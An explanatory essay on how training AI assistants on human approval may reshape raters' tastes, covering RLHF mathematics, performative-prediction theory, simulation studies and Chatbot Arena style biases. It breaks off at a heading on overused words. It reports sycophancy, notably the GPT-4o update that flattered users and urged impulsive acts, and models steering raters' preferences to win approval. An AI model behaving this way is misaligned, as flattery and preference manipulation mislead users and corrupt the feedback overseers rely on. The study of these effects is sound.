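# How AI assistants trained on human approval may change the tastes of later raters

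## How approval trains a model, and how a model could change the people who approve

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude get part of their manner from human approval. After training a language model on a very large body of text, the developer shows people pairs of the model's answers, records which answer each person prefers, and adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. This step is called preference tuning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters, whether they are paid annotators or ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. Developers repeat this process many times, and each round of collecting approval, training on it and releasing the result produces one model generation.

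The procedure uses people's judgments as a measurement, which is most useful when their tastes stay the same. But raters' tastes may change, because they read what assistants write, at work and at home. It would be a little surprising if years of this had no effect on what they like to read. If their tastes do change this way, developers tune the next generation of assistants on approval that the last generation helped shape.

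### From a choice between two answers to a trained assistant

The modern method was used on simulated robots and Atari-playing programs before it was applied to prose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train these programs towards goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as doing a backflip. They showed people two clips of a program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Such a program needs thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch, so the researchers fitted a second model to the human choices and used it in place of the human raters. About an hour of human time was enough for the backflip.

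Language assistants use the same arrangement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides it into steps. Developers start with a model that only continues text and train it on example questions and answers so that it responds like an assistant. They then collect raters' choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much raters would approve. Finally, the assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well.

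Turning choices into scores takes a little mathematics, which dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Give every answer a score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is then

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores split the raters evenly. If a leads by one point, 73% of choices should go to a, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

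Training the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If a scores one point higher than b and the rater chose a, the penalty (minus the logarithm of the predicted probability) is 0.31. If the rater chose b, the penalty is 1.31, and training narrows the gap in scores or reverses it. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which limits the predicted probability of any choice to 95%.

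Only the difference between scores matters here. As Lambert points out, adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons between two assistant answers can therefore reveal a change in raters only if it favours some answers over others. If people came to like everything assistants write more, and by the same amount, these comparisons would not show it.

Human approval is also only part of training. Software can check many answers in mathematics and programming, and developers now train heavily on these checks, which raters' tastes don't affect. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from raters' choices between pairs of answers. This makes little difference to the loop, because training still depends on those choices.

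### Taste and correctness

A rater's choice depends both on whether an answer is right, or does the job, and on the rater's taste, meaning the weight they give to features of style and manner. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. He illustrates the difference between taste and correctness with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he asked two assistants to write. A rater can't look up which poem is better, as they could look up who the president is.

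Taste is easiest to isolate when two answers have the same content. For example, one answer might give three pieces of advice on sleeping better (keep regular hours, skip the evening coffee, darken the room) in a plain sentence, while another gives them as three bullet points. A rater who reliably picks the bullets has a taste for bullets. If this taste is worth one point in the formula, the bulleted version wins 73% of the time. If the taste grows to two points, the bulleted version wins 88% of the time, though neither answer has changed.

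Now suppose the bulleted version contains a mistake that lowers its score by 1.5 points. Raters choose the faulty answer 38% of the time if their taste for bullets adds one point, and 62% of the time if it adds two. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a change in taste can affect accuracy as well as formatting. A reward model trained on the later raters' choices would steer an assistant towards the wrong answer, even though every rater had reported their preference honestly.

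Real comparisons are rarely so simple. Lambert's textbook contrasts a one-sentence reply about sleep, typical of an early model, with a later style of reply that has headings, a numbered list and a closing rule of thumb. The later reply also contains more advice, so a rater who picks it may want the advice and not care about the layout. A slide in Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows the same ambiguity. The annotator in its example chooses a longer answer, with some history and the Eiffel Tower, over the bare answer "Paris". Whether the extra material is useful or padding depends partly on what the reader needed and partly on taste, and a single recorded choice cannot separate them. Lambert's *Preference Data* explains that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong.

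### The four links

For assistants to change the tastes of later raters, and for that change to feed back into assistants, four things have to happen:

1. Approval shapes the model's style.
2. That style reaches the public.
3. Exposure to it changes what people like.
4. The changed people supply the approval for the next model.

The weakest of these four limits how strong the loop can be. If any one of them fails completely, there is no loop, however strong the other three are.

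Preference tuning is meant to shape a model's style through approval, so this effect is the least doubtful part. Lambert says it can also have unintended effects, because raters tend to favour long answers, certain formatting and sycophancy (flattery, or agreement with whatever the user already believes), and the finished model can pick up these preferences.

An assistant's style reaches the public through its answers and through what people write with its help. Raters may be among the people most exposed to it. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the current family of models, because those comparisons are the most informative about the model's own habits. Professional annotators therefore spend their working days reading text in the newest models' style. Lambert says it is an open question how repetitive labelling affects a person's own preferences.

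Before any measurement, the least certain step seems to be whether exposure to a style changes how much people like it. Whether this has happened to users of assistants has to be measured. People may grow fond of a style they meet every day, or they may get sick of it. If they get sick of it, the loop corrects itself, because raters mark the style down in the next round and the next model uses it less.

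People whose tastes a model has changed might also fail to influence later training for more ordinary reasons. A developer might keep training on a collection of old choices. Raters might follow written instructions so closely that their own taste hardly matters, although Lambert leaves open whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. AI systems might also do a growing share of the rating, which would at least put a step between the public's taste and the training data.

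None of this requires training to reward a model for changing anyone. The loop could run entirely as a side effect.

### Where the worry comes from

People who study recommender systems, the software that picks what to show next in a news or video feed, studied this problem before most people who study chatbots. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting more accurately, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. They noted that the same problem can arise wherever human feedback is used in training, because one way to score better is to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. They did not think all such changes were bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing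 the crashes it predicts.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean, Zick and Lambert, 2022) gave the name exo-feedback to cases in which a system's environment shifts in response to it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) then used chatbots as its running example and observed that a conversation may influence a user long after it ends. It called for developers to keep a running public record of what a deployed system optimizes and how its surroundings respond.

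*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) is the closest early treatment of preference tuning itself. It argues from the history of reinforcement learning, which developed on problems with a fixed reward, where the same move in the same position always earns the same score. RLHF kept the methods but replaced the fixed reward with human preferences, which drift constantly. The practice therefore relies on the rarely stated assumption that this drift does not spoil the reward model as a target. The paper also warns of complex feedback once developers tune popular models on users' experiences. It mostly lists neglected questions, and it neither measures drift nor focuses on style.

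Later work made the idea more exact. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out a formal framework in which an AI system's actions can change the preferences used to judge it. The paper credits the basic argument to earlier writing by Russell and by Carroll. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes the full loop, in which models learn from human preference data while their output influences human preferences. It distinguishes this loop from model collapse, the decay of models that train on their own output, which can happen without any change in people's tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) expresses the loop as a pair of equations. Its approach resembles research on performative prediction, which studies models whose release changes the data they later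 receive. The paper assumes that people's preferences move towards the model's average output, so its equations can show what would follow from that movement but not that it occurs.

### Why approval of newer models can rise

If 60% of users give one generation of an assistant a thumbs-up and 70% give its successor one, the reason will often be that the answers improved. But the raters may also be different people, or the same people may have come to like different things.

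Taste drift here means a change of taste in the same people. A change in who the users are can look the same from outside. Krueger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a media outlet that publishes inflammatory material. Moderate readers leave, those with extreme views stay, and the outlet's figures improve though no reader has changed their mind. Something similar could happen to an assistant that uses many emojis. Users who cannot stand emojis leave, and average approval rises. The assistant caused that rise, and a developer who tunes on the remaining users will get still more emojis, so the practical result may be much the same as with taste drift. But because no one's taste has changed, a remedy for taste drift would not solve the problem, while recruiting a steadier panel of raters might.

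A subtler mistake is to confuse learning with a change in taste. A rater may distrust an unfamiliar layout, use it for a month, and find that it makes mistakes easier to spot. Approval rises because the rater has learned something true about how well the answers work. It would be odd to count that as drift, though it will look like drift in the data.

Even a real change in people's tastes may not come from AI. Tastes in prose changed long before chatbots, and reading on phones, a new fashion in office memos or an employer's training course could each make people fonder of short paragraphs and lists. Model-induced drift is only the part of the change that would not have happened without exposure to earlier models. A rise in approval is therefore very weak evidence for the loop.

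### How this differs from exploiting a fixed weakness

Most discussion of what goes wrong in preference tuning concerns weaknesses that raters had before assistants existed. For instance, raters like to hear that they are right, so a model tuned on their choices may learn to flatter them. Approval then rises while the answers get no better, or get worse. The model exploits a flaw in the raters' standard without changing that standard.

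With taste drift, raters' standards change, so the same answer can gain approval from one year to the next. A fixed weakness could not cause this. Taste drift is also harder to talk a rater out of. A rater who learns that a flattering answer was false will usually want to take back the vote, but one who has come to enjoy bulleted answers has no such reason to. In practice, taste drift and fixed weaknesses may well mix, since a mild weakness for long answers could grow stronger in people who read long answers all day.

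This distinction affects the choice of remedy. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training stopped the program from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. Collecting new judgements is sensible while people's tastes stay the same, but if their tastes are changing, it also passes those changes on to the next model. Going back to old judgements creates a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot tuned to what a user endorsed at the start, including unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, even though the user might otherwise have come to question them.

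## The mathematics of a model and its raters changing together

A developer who keeps collecting new approval from raters is training a model on tastes that are changing, and each release changes them again. Whether the model and the raters' tastes ever stabilize depends on how people respond to a new model. Several groups of researchers have assumed a particular response and worked out what follows. The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions about people are much less certain.

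### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky-looking ones more interest. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a source the model cannot affect. Perdomo and colleagues replaced that source with a distribution map, a rule that gives the data people would produce after the release of each possible model. For an assistant, the map would give the choices raters would make after they had used it for some time.

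Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that follow its release. The performative risk of a model is its average loss (a number that is higher when the model does worse) on its own data:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z, θ), with data z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula, because a new release changes both the answers and the people who judge them.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model brought about. To test for optimality, a developer would have to compare models that are each tested on the people they have shaped. Testing for stability is much easier because every model is tested on the same people, those the current model has shaped. If the current model still has the lowest loss, retraining returns it unchanged.

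Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the published forecast is 0.5 + θ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. A forecaster starts at 70%, sees heads 74% of the time, and changes the forecast to 74%. Heads then come up 74.8% of the time. With further updates, the forecast soon settles at 75%, the stable forecast, which exactly matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is 83%. The coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but the error is 0.183 instead of 0.188 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

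A model can therefore reach a low loss by fitting the data as they are or by changing them so they are easier to fit. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these learning and steering. A performatively optimal assistant might be one that has made its raters easy to please. "Optimal" here refers only to the developer's loss, not to anyone's welfare.

### When retraining settles down

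Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1

where

- sensitivity is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit;
- smoothness is how much the data's pull on the model can change when the data move by one unit (a small number means a smooth loss);
- curvature is how steeply the loss climbs as the model leaves its best setting, and so how firmly a given set of data pins the model down.

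Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth of its starting value. The forecast in the coin example settled quickly because the distance shrank to a fifth each round.

If people respond too strongly or too abruptly, retraining may never settle. In the simplest counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the prediction jumps between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. Raters who turned against any style as soon as most answers used it would likewise keep a developer switching styles.

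The condition probably fails often. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls such restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Doctors, for instance, may treat every patient whose predicted risk passes a fixed cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether someone gets the drug. Farina and Perdomo avoid the restriction by letting the developer draw at random from a set of models instead of releasing one. For a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley), they can always find a stable mixture of models, however people respond. But the number of releases their method needs grows with the number of the model's parameters, which makes it impractical for a language model with billions of them.

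### A stable model can be the worst one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber. The data a developer collects after releasing such a model give no reason to change it, but they don't show how people would have responded to a different model.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining leads to the worst model available. In a numerical version, the model has one setting, θ, between −1 and 1. After its release, people produce the value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. A developer who starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.25 (lower is better). On the data from that release, θ = 0.75 would have a loss of −0.28, so the developer switches. People respond to the switch, z falls, and the actual loss rises to −0.14. Each further round also looks like an improvement on the existing data but raises the actual loss.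 The model converges to θ = 0, where the loss is as high as it can be and retraining no longer changes the model. The convergence condition holds throughout, with a ratio of 0.75.

This case is constructed, and Perdomo and colleagues proved a more reassuring result. If the loss changes only gradually with the data, stable and optimal models lie close together whenever people respond weakly to the model. Miller and colleagues reply that the guaranteed distance is often too large to be useful. Five years later, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) still lists the question of when stable models are also optimal as open.

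If retraining brought an assistant to a stable point, new ratings would give the developer no reason to change it. The assistant would suit raters whose tastes it had shaped, and they might approve of it warmly. Their approval would not show that the assistant served them well, or that they would have chosen to acquire those tastes.

The basic theory also assumes that the distribution map depends only on the current model, so releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times. But a rater who has read bulleted answers for five years will presumably judge a plain paragraph differently from a newcomer, even if both use the same assistant today. To describe this, the equations have to track taste separately from the model.

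### Selection when taste stays fixed

Selection has strong effects even when nobody's taste changes, and these effects are easy to mistake for changes in taste. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and JourneyDB, a public training dataset, contains the enlarged pictures. A later model trained on JourneyDB copies what people picked, even without data on the pictures they rejected.

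In their equations, each output x has a fixed score r(x), and people pick it from a set of candidates with a probability proportional to e^r(x). For two candidates this is the Bradley–Terry formula. When the sets are large, one round of selection and retraining gives

new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) ÷ (average of e^r over the model's outputs)

An output becomes more common if it scores above this average and rarer if it scores below. The average rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the spread of scores, so it keeps rising until people like all the remaining outputs equally. In the end the model produces only the outputs with the highest score. If several are tied, they keep their original proportions relative to one another.

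Small sets of candidates limit how fast any output's share can grow. If people choose from two outputs at a time, an output's share can at most double in a round, and with four it can at most quadruple.

Ferbach and colleagues also found that this process is closely linked to RLHF, which normally includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. With large sets, t rounds of selection and copying give the same result as RLHF with that penalty set to 1/t. Over many rounds, users who pick their favourite pictures do much the same job as paid annotators, except that the penalty weakens with each round.

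They tested the theory on a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. A classifier stood in for the user and favoured whatever looked most like an airplane. Within ten rounds the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes. In another run the classifier favoured any picture it could label with confidence, whatever the class. Because some classes are easier to label than others, the mix of classes became steadily more uneven.

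Mixing in data from outside the loop kept the classes roughly even while the average score still rose. If people choose from K candidates, the theory guarantees that the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference data as long as selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. For Midjourney, which offers four pictures, that limit would be a quarter.

In all of this, people get more of what they already liked. Variety does fall, but this is not evidence that anyone's taste has changed.

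### Letting taste move as well

Wei and colleagues kept this set-up and added a rule for taste. They describe each kind of output by a list of features and taste by a matching list of weights, w. They multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results to get the score, which lies between −1 and 1. One of their examples uses five writing styles (formal, casual, poetic, technical and humorous) and users who mostly like casual prose.

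Each round then has three steps. People first choose among the candidates:

chance of picking x is proportional to e^(τ × score of x)

The number τ is the sharpness of choice. At τ = 0 people pick at random, and at high values they nearly always pick whatever scores best. The developer then trains the next model on a mixture:

new model = (1 − η) × reference data + η × selected outputs

Here η is the share of the training data that comes from selected outputs. Finally, taste moves towards what the new model writes:

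new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the new model's output

The adaptation rate β is the fraction of the old taste that each round replaces. At β = 0, taste never changes, and the equations reduce to those of Ferbach and colleagues. At β = 1, people like whatever they were last shown.

Without reference data (η = 1), every kind of output has its own equilibrium. Suppose a model writes only casual prose and its raters like only casual prose. The raters have nothing else to select, so retraining doesn't change the model. What they read matches what they like, so their taste doesn't change either. The same is true of formal, poetic, technical and humorous prose. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in, and they prove that a loop that starts close enough to one of these equilibria will converge to it.

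The theorem's "close enough" condition is quite strict. If the styles have no features in common, the theorem applies only when the model already writes the winning style more than 87.5% of the time and taste is within 0.25 of pure liking for it. The paper's introduction goes further than the theorem and describes any item that people slightly prefer at the start as the eventual winner. This is true when taste is fixed but can fail when taste changes.

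### An example with two styles

In this example, two styles, A and B, have no features in common. People choose from large sets with a sharpness of 2, taste adapts at β = 0.2, and the developer uses no reference data. Raters start with a mild preference for A (weights of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B), but the model writes A only 10% of the time.

In the first round, selection multiplies A's share by e^(2 × 0.55), about 3.00, and B's by e^(2 × 0.45), about 2.46. That gives 0.300 for A and 2.214 for B. Dividing by the total gives A a share of 12%, an increase, as expected for the style people prefer.

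But raters are now reading B 88% of the time. Their weight for A becomes 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.464, and their weight for B becomes 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.536. After one round they favour B by about 0.07, and selection works against A from then on.

| Round | A's share of output | Weight for A | Weight for B | A's share if taste were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 10% |
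| 1 | 12% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 12% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.39 | 0.61 | 14% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 17% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.22 | 0.78 | 23% |

Raters preferred A at first but saw B more often, and after two rounds they favour B by 0.22 and A's share is falling. If their taste had stayed fixed, A would have passed 50% in the eleventh round and eventually taken over.

The raters' average score for the model's output rises from 0.46 to 0.77 in five rounds, which would look like excellent progress to a developer. By the raters' original taste, the output has become slightly worse, falling from 0.46 to 0.45, while a model that wrote only A would have scored 0.55. Both lock-ins are equilibria, and the raters end up giving full marks in either one, so a developer cannot tell from later approval which style the original raters would have chosen.

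The result depends on how quickly the raters' tastes adapt compared with the model. For A to win, taste must adapt very slowly, so that selection has time to make A common before people lose interest in it. At β = 0.01, A climbs for about 23 rounds to just under 40% and then loses, while at β = 0.005 it wins. Wei and colleagues set β by hand and do not estimate it for real people, so the equations alone cannot show whether A would win with an actual assistant.

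### What reference data change

Reference data are the same in every round, so they keep pulling the loop back towards the same place. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough of them only one equilibrium remains, and the loop reaches it from any starting point. They guarantee this when

η × (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1

where L₁ limits how strongly a change in the model can affect the next round's selected outputs, and L₂ limits how strongly a change in taste can. Both grow very fast with the sharpness of choice: L₁ = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L₂ = 2τe^(4τ).

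This makes the condition strict. At a sharpness of 1, where choices are still fairly random, selected outputs must stay below about 0.3% of the training data. At a sharpness of 2, the value in the example above, the limit is about one part in 30,000. At 5, the value Wei and colleagues used in their experiments, it is roughly one part in ten billion.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the worst case at every step, and Wei and colleagues say that a developer can exceed it in practice. The two-style example can be solved directly. If the reference data contain equal amounts of A and B and the sharpness is 2, there is a single equilibrium whenever selected outputs make up less than half of the training data. Above one half, lock-in returns in a milder form. With 80% selected outputs and the same starting numbers as before, B ends up at about 88% of the output.

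The theorem's main practical weakness is that its guarantee covers only training sets made almost entirely of reference data, not the mixtures a developer might really use.

At any equilibrium, taste has stopped changing, which under the taste rule can only happen when it equals the average features of the model's output. This holds for any value of β and any initial taste. In the two-style example with plenty of balanced reference data, raters who began with a preference for A end up indifferent between A and B. The reference data preserve variety in the output but not the raters' original taste, and whoever chooses those data in effect chooses what the raters will come to like.

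### Experiments with a simulated user

Wei and colleagues tested their equations on image and text generators, without human participants. In every run, the "preferences" were a short list of numbers that a program updated using the taste rule above.

In the main experiment, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 produced 10,000 pictures a round. A simulated user selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on these for the next round. The user initially preferred only airplanes. Without reference data (ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures), airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate in the same way. When reference data made up 90% of the training data, all ten classes stayed close to equal from either starting point. This mixture was stable even though it had about a billion times more selected data than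 the theorem allows at this sharpness.

The collapse is a weak test of changing taste, however. The user wanted only airplanes from the first round, so the generator only had to move towards an existing taste. The user's adaptation rate was 0.01, so at least 82% of the original taste remained after 20 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues got the same collapse with a taste that never changed. Wei and colleagues attribute the shift to the data mixture, not to changes in taste. When they raised the adaptation rate to 0.3, the collapse slowed, because the generator's early output was still varied and diluted the user's liking for airplanes before airplanes became common enough to restore it.

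Results for text were similar but noisier. Wei and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news items in four topics, with a user who wanted sports. Without reference data, the share of sports passed 90% by the tenth round. But the mix of topics fluctuated from round to round, and GPT-2 did not reproduce an even mix when trained only on evenly mixed reference data. The experiment also tested topics rather than styles.

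The paper's most practical part is a method for choosing reference data at the lowest cost. In one test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. They set the price of a reference picture at 25 to 30 units for these classes and 1 unit for airplanes and cars. Their method assumes the worst case, in which people select no frogs, horses, ships or trucks, so the reference data must supply the full 8% of each. If a third of the training data are reference data, each of these classes must make up about 24% of the reference set. Together the four classes take up 97% of the set, and the cheapest pictures fill the rest.

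The designed mix cost 44,043 units a round and kept all four classes above 8%. An even mix of all ten classes cost 41,000 when it made up half of the training data, but all four classes fell short of the target. When it made up four-fifths, it met the target but cost 65,600. An even mix of intermediate size would probably have met the target for less, so the designed mix may well save less than the third this comparison suggests. In the text experiment, the designed mix cost more than either even mix and narrowly missed its target, with 14% world news instead of 15%.

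To use this method on an assistant's style, a developer would have to choose in advance which styles to protect and be able to detect them automatically. Wei and colleagues also note that someone could use the same method to suppress particular content.

### Several models, and users who leave

An assistant's raters also read its competitors' output, and developers sometimes train one model on text that another has written. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models linked through their training data. Each trains on real data, its own output and the other's, and users select some of that output. The pair still stabilizes if both models use enough real data. But giving one model more human-selected data no longer reliably brings it closer to what its users want. The extra data also changes the other model, whose output feeds back into the first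 model's training and can weaken or even reverse the improvement. This can happen even though the paper assumes that each model's users have fixed tastes.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied a loop in which a model affects who uses it. If a model serves one group badly, that group sends fewer requests, and the next model has less data from that group to learn from. Wang and colleagues simulated the users' feedback because they had no access to companies' real records. In the simulation, the loop worsened one of the two kinds of bias they measured and reduced the other.

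### Which way taste moves

The equations of Wei and colleagues simplify people by assuming that all raters share one taste and read only this model's answers, with no books, colleagues or rival assistants to influence them. The equations also include nothing to stop raters' taste for any feature from drifting. If accuracy were one of the features, raters who read mostly wrong answers would gradually come to prefer wrong answers. That seems too pessimistic, since people who act on a wrong answer often find out that it was wrong.

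The most important assumption is that taste always moves towards the model's output, with no boredom or backlash. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues consider people whose response levels off, or who respond more weakly to some outputs than to others, but their tastes all still move in the same direction. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) instead builds on three separate psychological effects, each of which leads to a different taste rule: the mere exposure effect, operant conditioning (learning from reward) and hedonic adaptation (getting used to things, so that they please less).

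With the same numbers, the two-style example turns out very differently if taste moves towards the mirror image of the model's output, so that reading B 88% of the time makes people want A. A's share then passes 50% in the fifth round and peaks at about 72% in the seventh. By then raters have started to tire of it, and B recovers. The swings get smaller, and the model settles towards an even split between the two styles without any reference data.

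## Whose approval is used, and what it does to a model's style

The equations above assume a single group of raters, whose approval is used directly to train the next model. Real developers collect approval from several groups and combine it with other training signals. Some groups' ratings would reflect a change in public taste within a few months, while others' might never reflect it. The large companies publish little about how they combine these sources, so any estimate of how strongly public taste affects the next model is partly guesswork.

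### Four routes into training

Paid annotators may pick up a new taste as early as anyone, but it reaches the model only when the developer buys new comparisons, and some developers start from old ones. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports a set of more than 200,000 preference pairs that grew from existing public collections. Any old choices that remain in such a set reflect the tastes of the people who made them, so a change in public taste could take years to show up in the model.

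Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users are a much faster route. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. If each update used fresh clicks, a new taste among users could affect the model within two or three months.

On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. A new taste would appear in the ranking once enough people had voted, and developers who want a high rank have a reason to follow it. The votes may reach developers later or not at all. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), the technical report of a similar site, says the site will withhold from outsiders the votes behind its ranking and any similar data less than 60 days old. Voters also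 differ from the general public. Showdown's voters have a median age of 31, and 89% have a college degree.

The slowest route is probably the AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. In a small example from *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), an AI judge compared 382 pairs of answers twice. The researchers kept the 307 pairs that got the same verdict both times and used those verdicts directly as preference data, without a reward model.

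An AI judge's taste comes from its training text and any human choices its developers used to tune it, so it reflects older human taste. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews such judges' known habits of favouring long answers, their own writing and text they find easy to predict. Its main finding is that later training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference, as a judge, for predictable writing. If later training has similarly little effect on judges' other tastes, a change in public taste would reach judges mainly through new text from the internet, and would never reach a judge that its developer had stopped updating.

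### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented case of a model trained directly on user approval is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

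In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks alone contributed.

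User approval then counted again when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' response and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollback shows how directly user feedback can change a model. But the episode seems to reflect a weakness for agreement that users already had rather than a change in their tastes, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had come to like agreement more.

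In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should reduce flattery if people tire of it. But long-term satisfaction comes from people who have had months to get used to a model's manner, so giving it more weight may also bring more of any change in their tastes into training.

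### What weakens the link

Developers can hold a model to written guidelines, regardless of what users prefer. OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before April 2025. They did not prevent the failure that month, partly because none of the tests before release tracked sycophancy. A rule against flattery is easy to write, but much of a model's style, such as its sentence rhythm, favourite words and how often it uses lists, is hard to write rules for, so raters' taste has more influence over it.

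Expert raters can notice what ordinary users miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did. After the rollback, the company said it would let such judgements block a release even when user tests looked good. But experts who test models for a living see a lot of model output, so their own tastes may change.

Automatic checks limit this effect the most because they don't depend on taste. They probably help least with essays, emails and advice, where style matters most and there is usually nothing to check automatically.

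### Length and formatting

Votes on Chatbot Arena give a rough idea of which features of style people reward. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula that produces the ranking. With length as the only feature of style, their version is

P(a over b) = σ(β_a − β_b + γz)

where β is the strength of each model and z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. Dividing in this way makes a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) matter more between short answers. It gives a z of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The number γ, which they estimate from the votes, shows how strongly voters lean towards the longer answer. They also included headings, bold text and lists.

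GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models from 2024, fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect.

A year later, Scale AI found much the same thing with newer models. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful work.

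Raters' preference for longer answers is not entirely a matter of taste. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better. Removing the effect of length therefore also removes some real merit. But a developer who tunes on the raw votes will get longer answers whether or not the length is useful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several stylistic biases in reward models to patterns in the human choices behind them, and argues that ordinary RLHF magnifies those patterns.

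### "Delve" and other overused words

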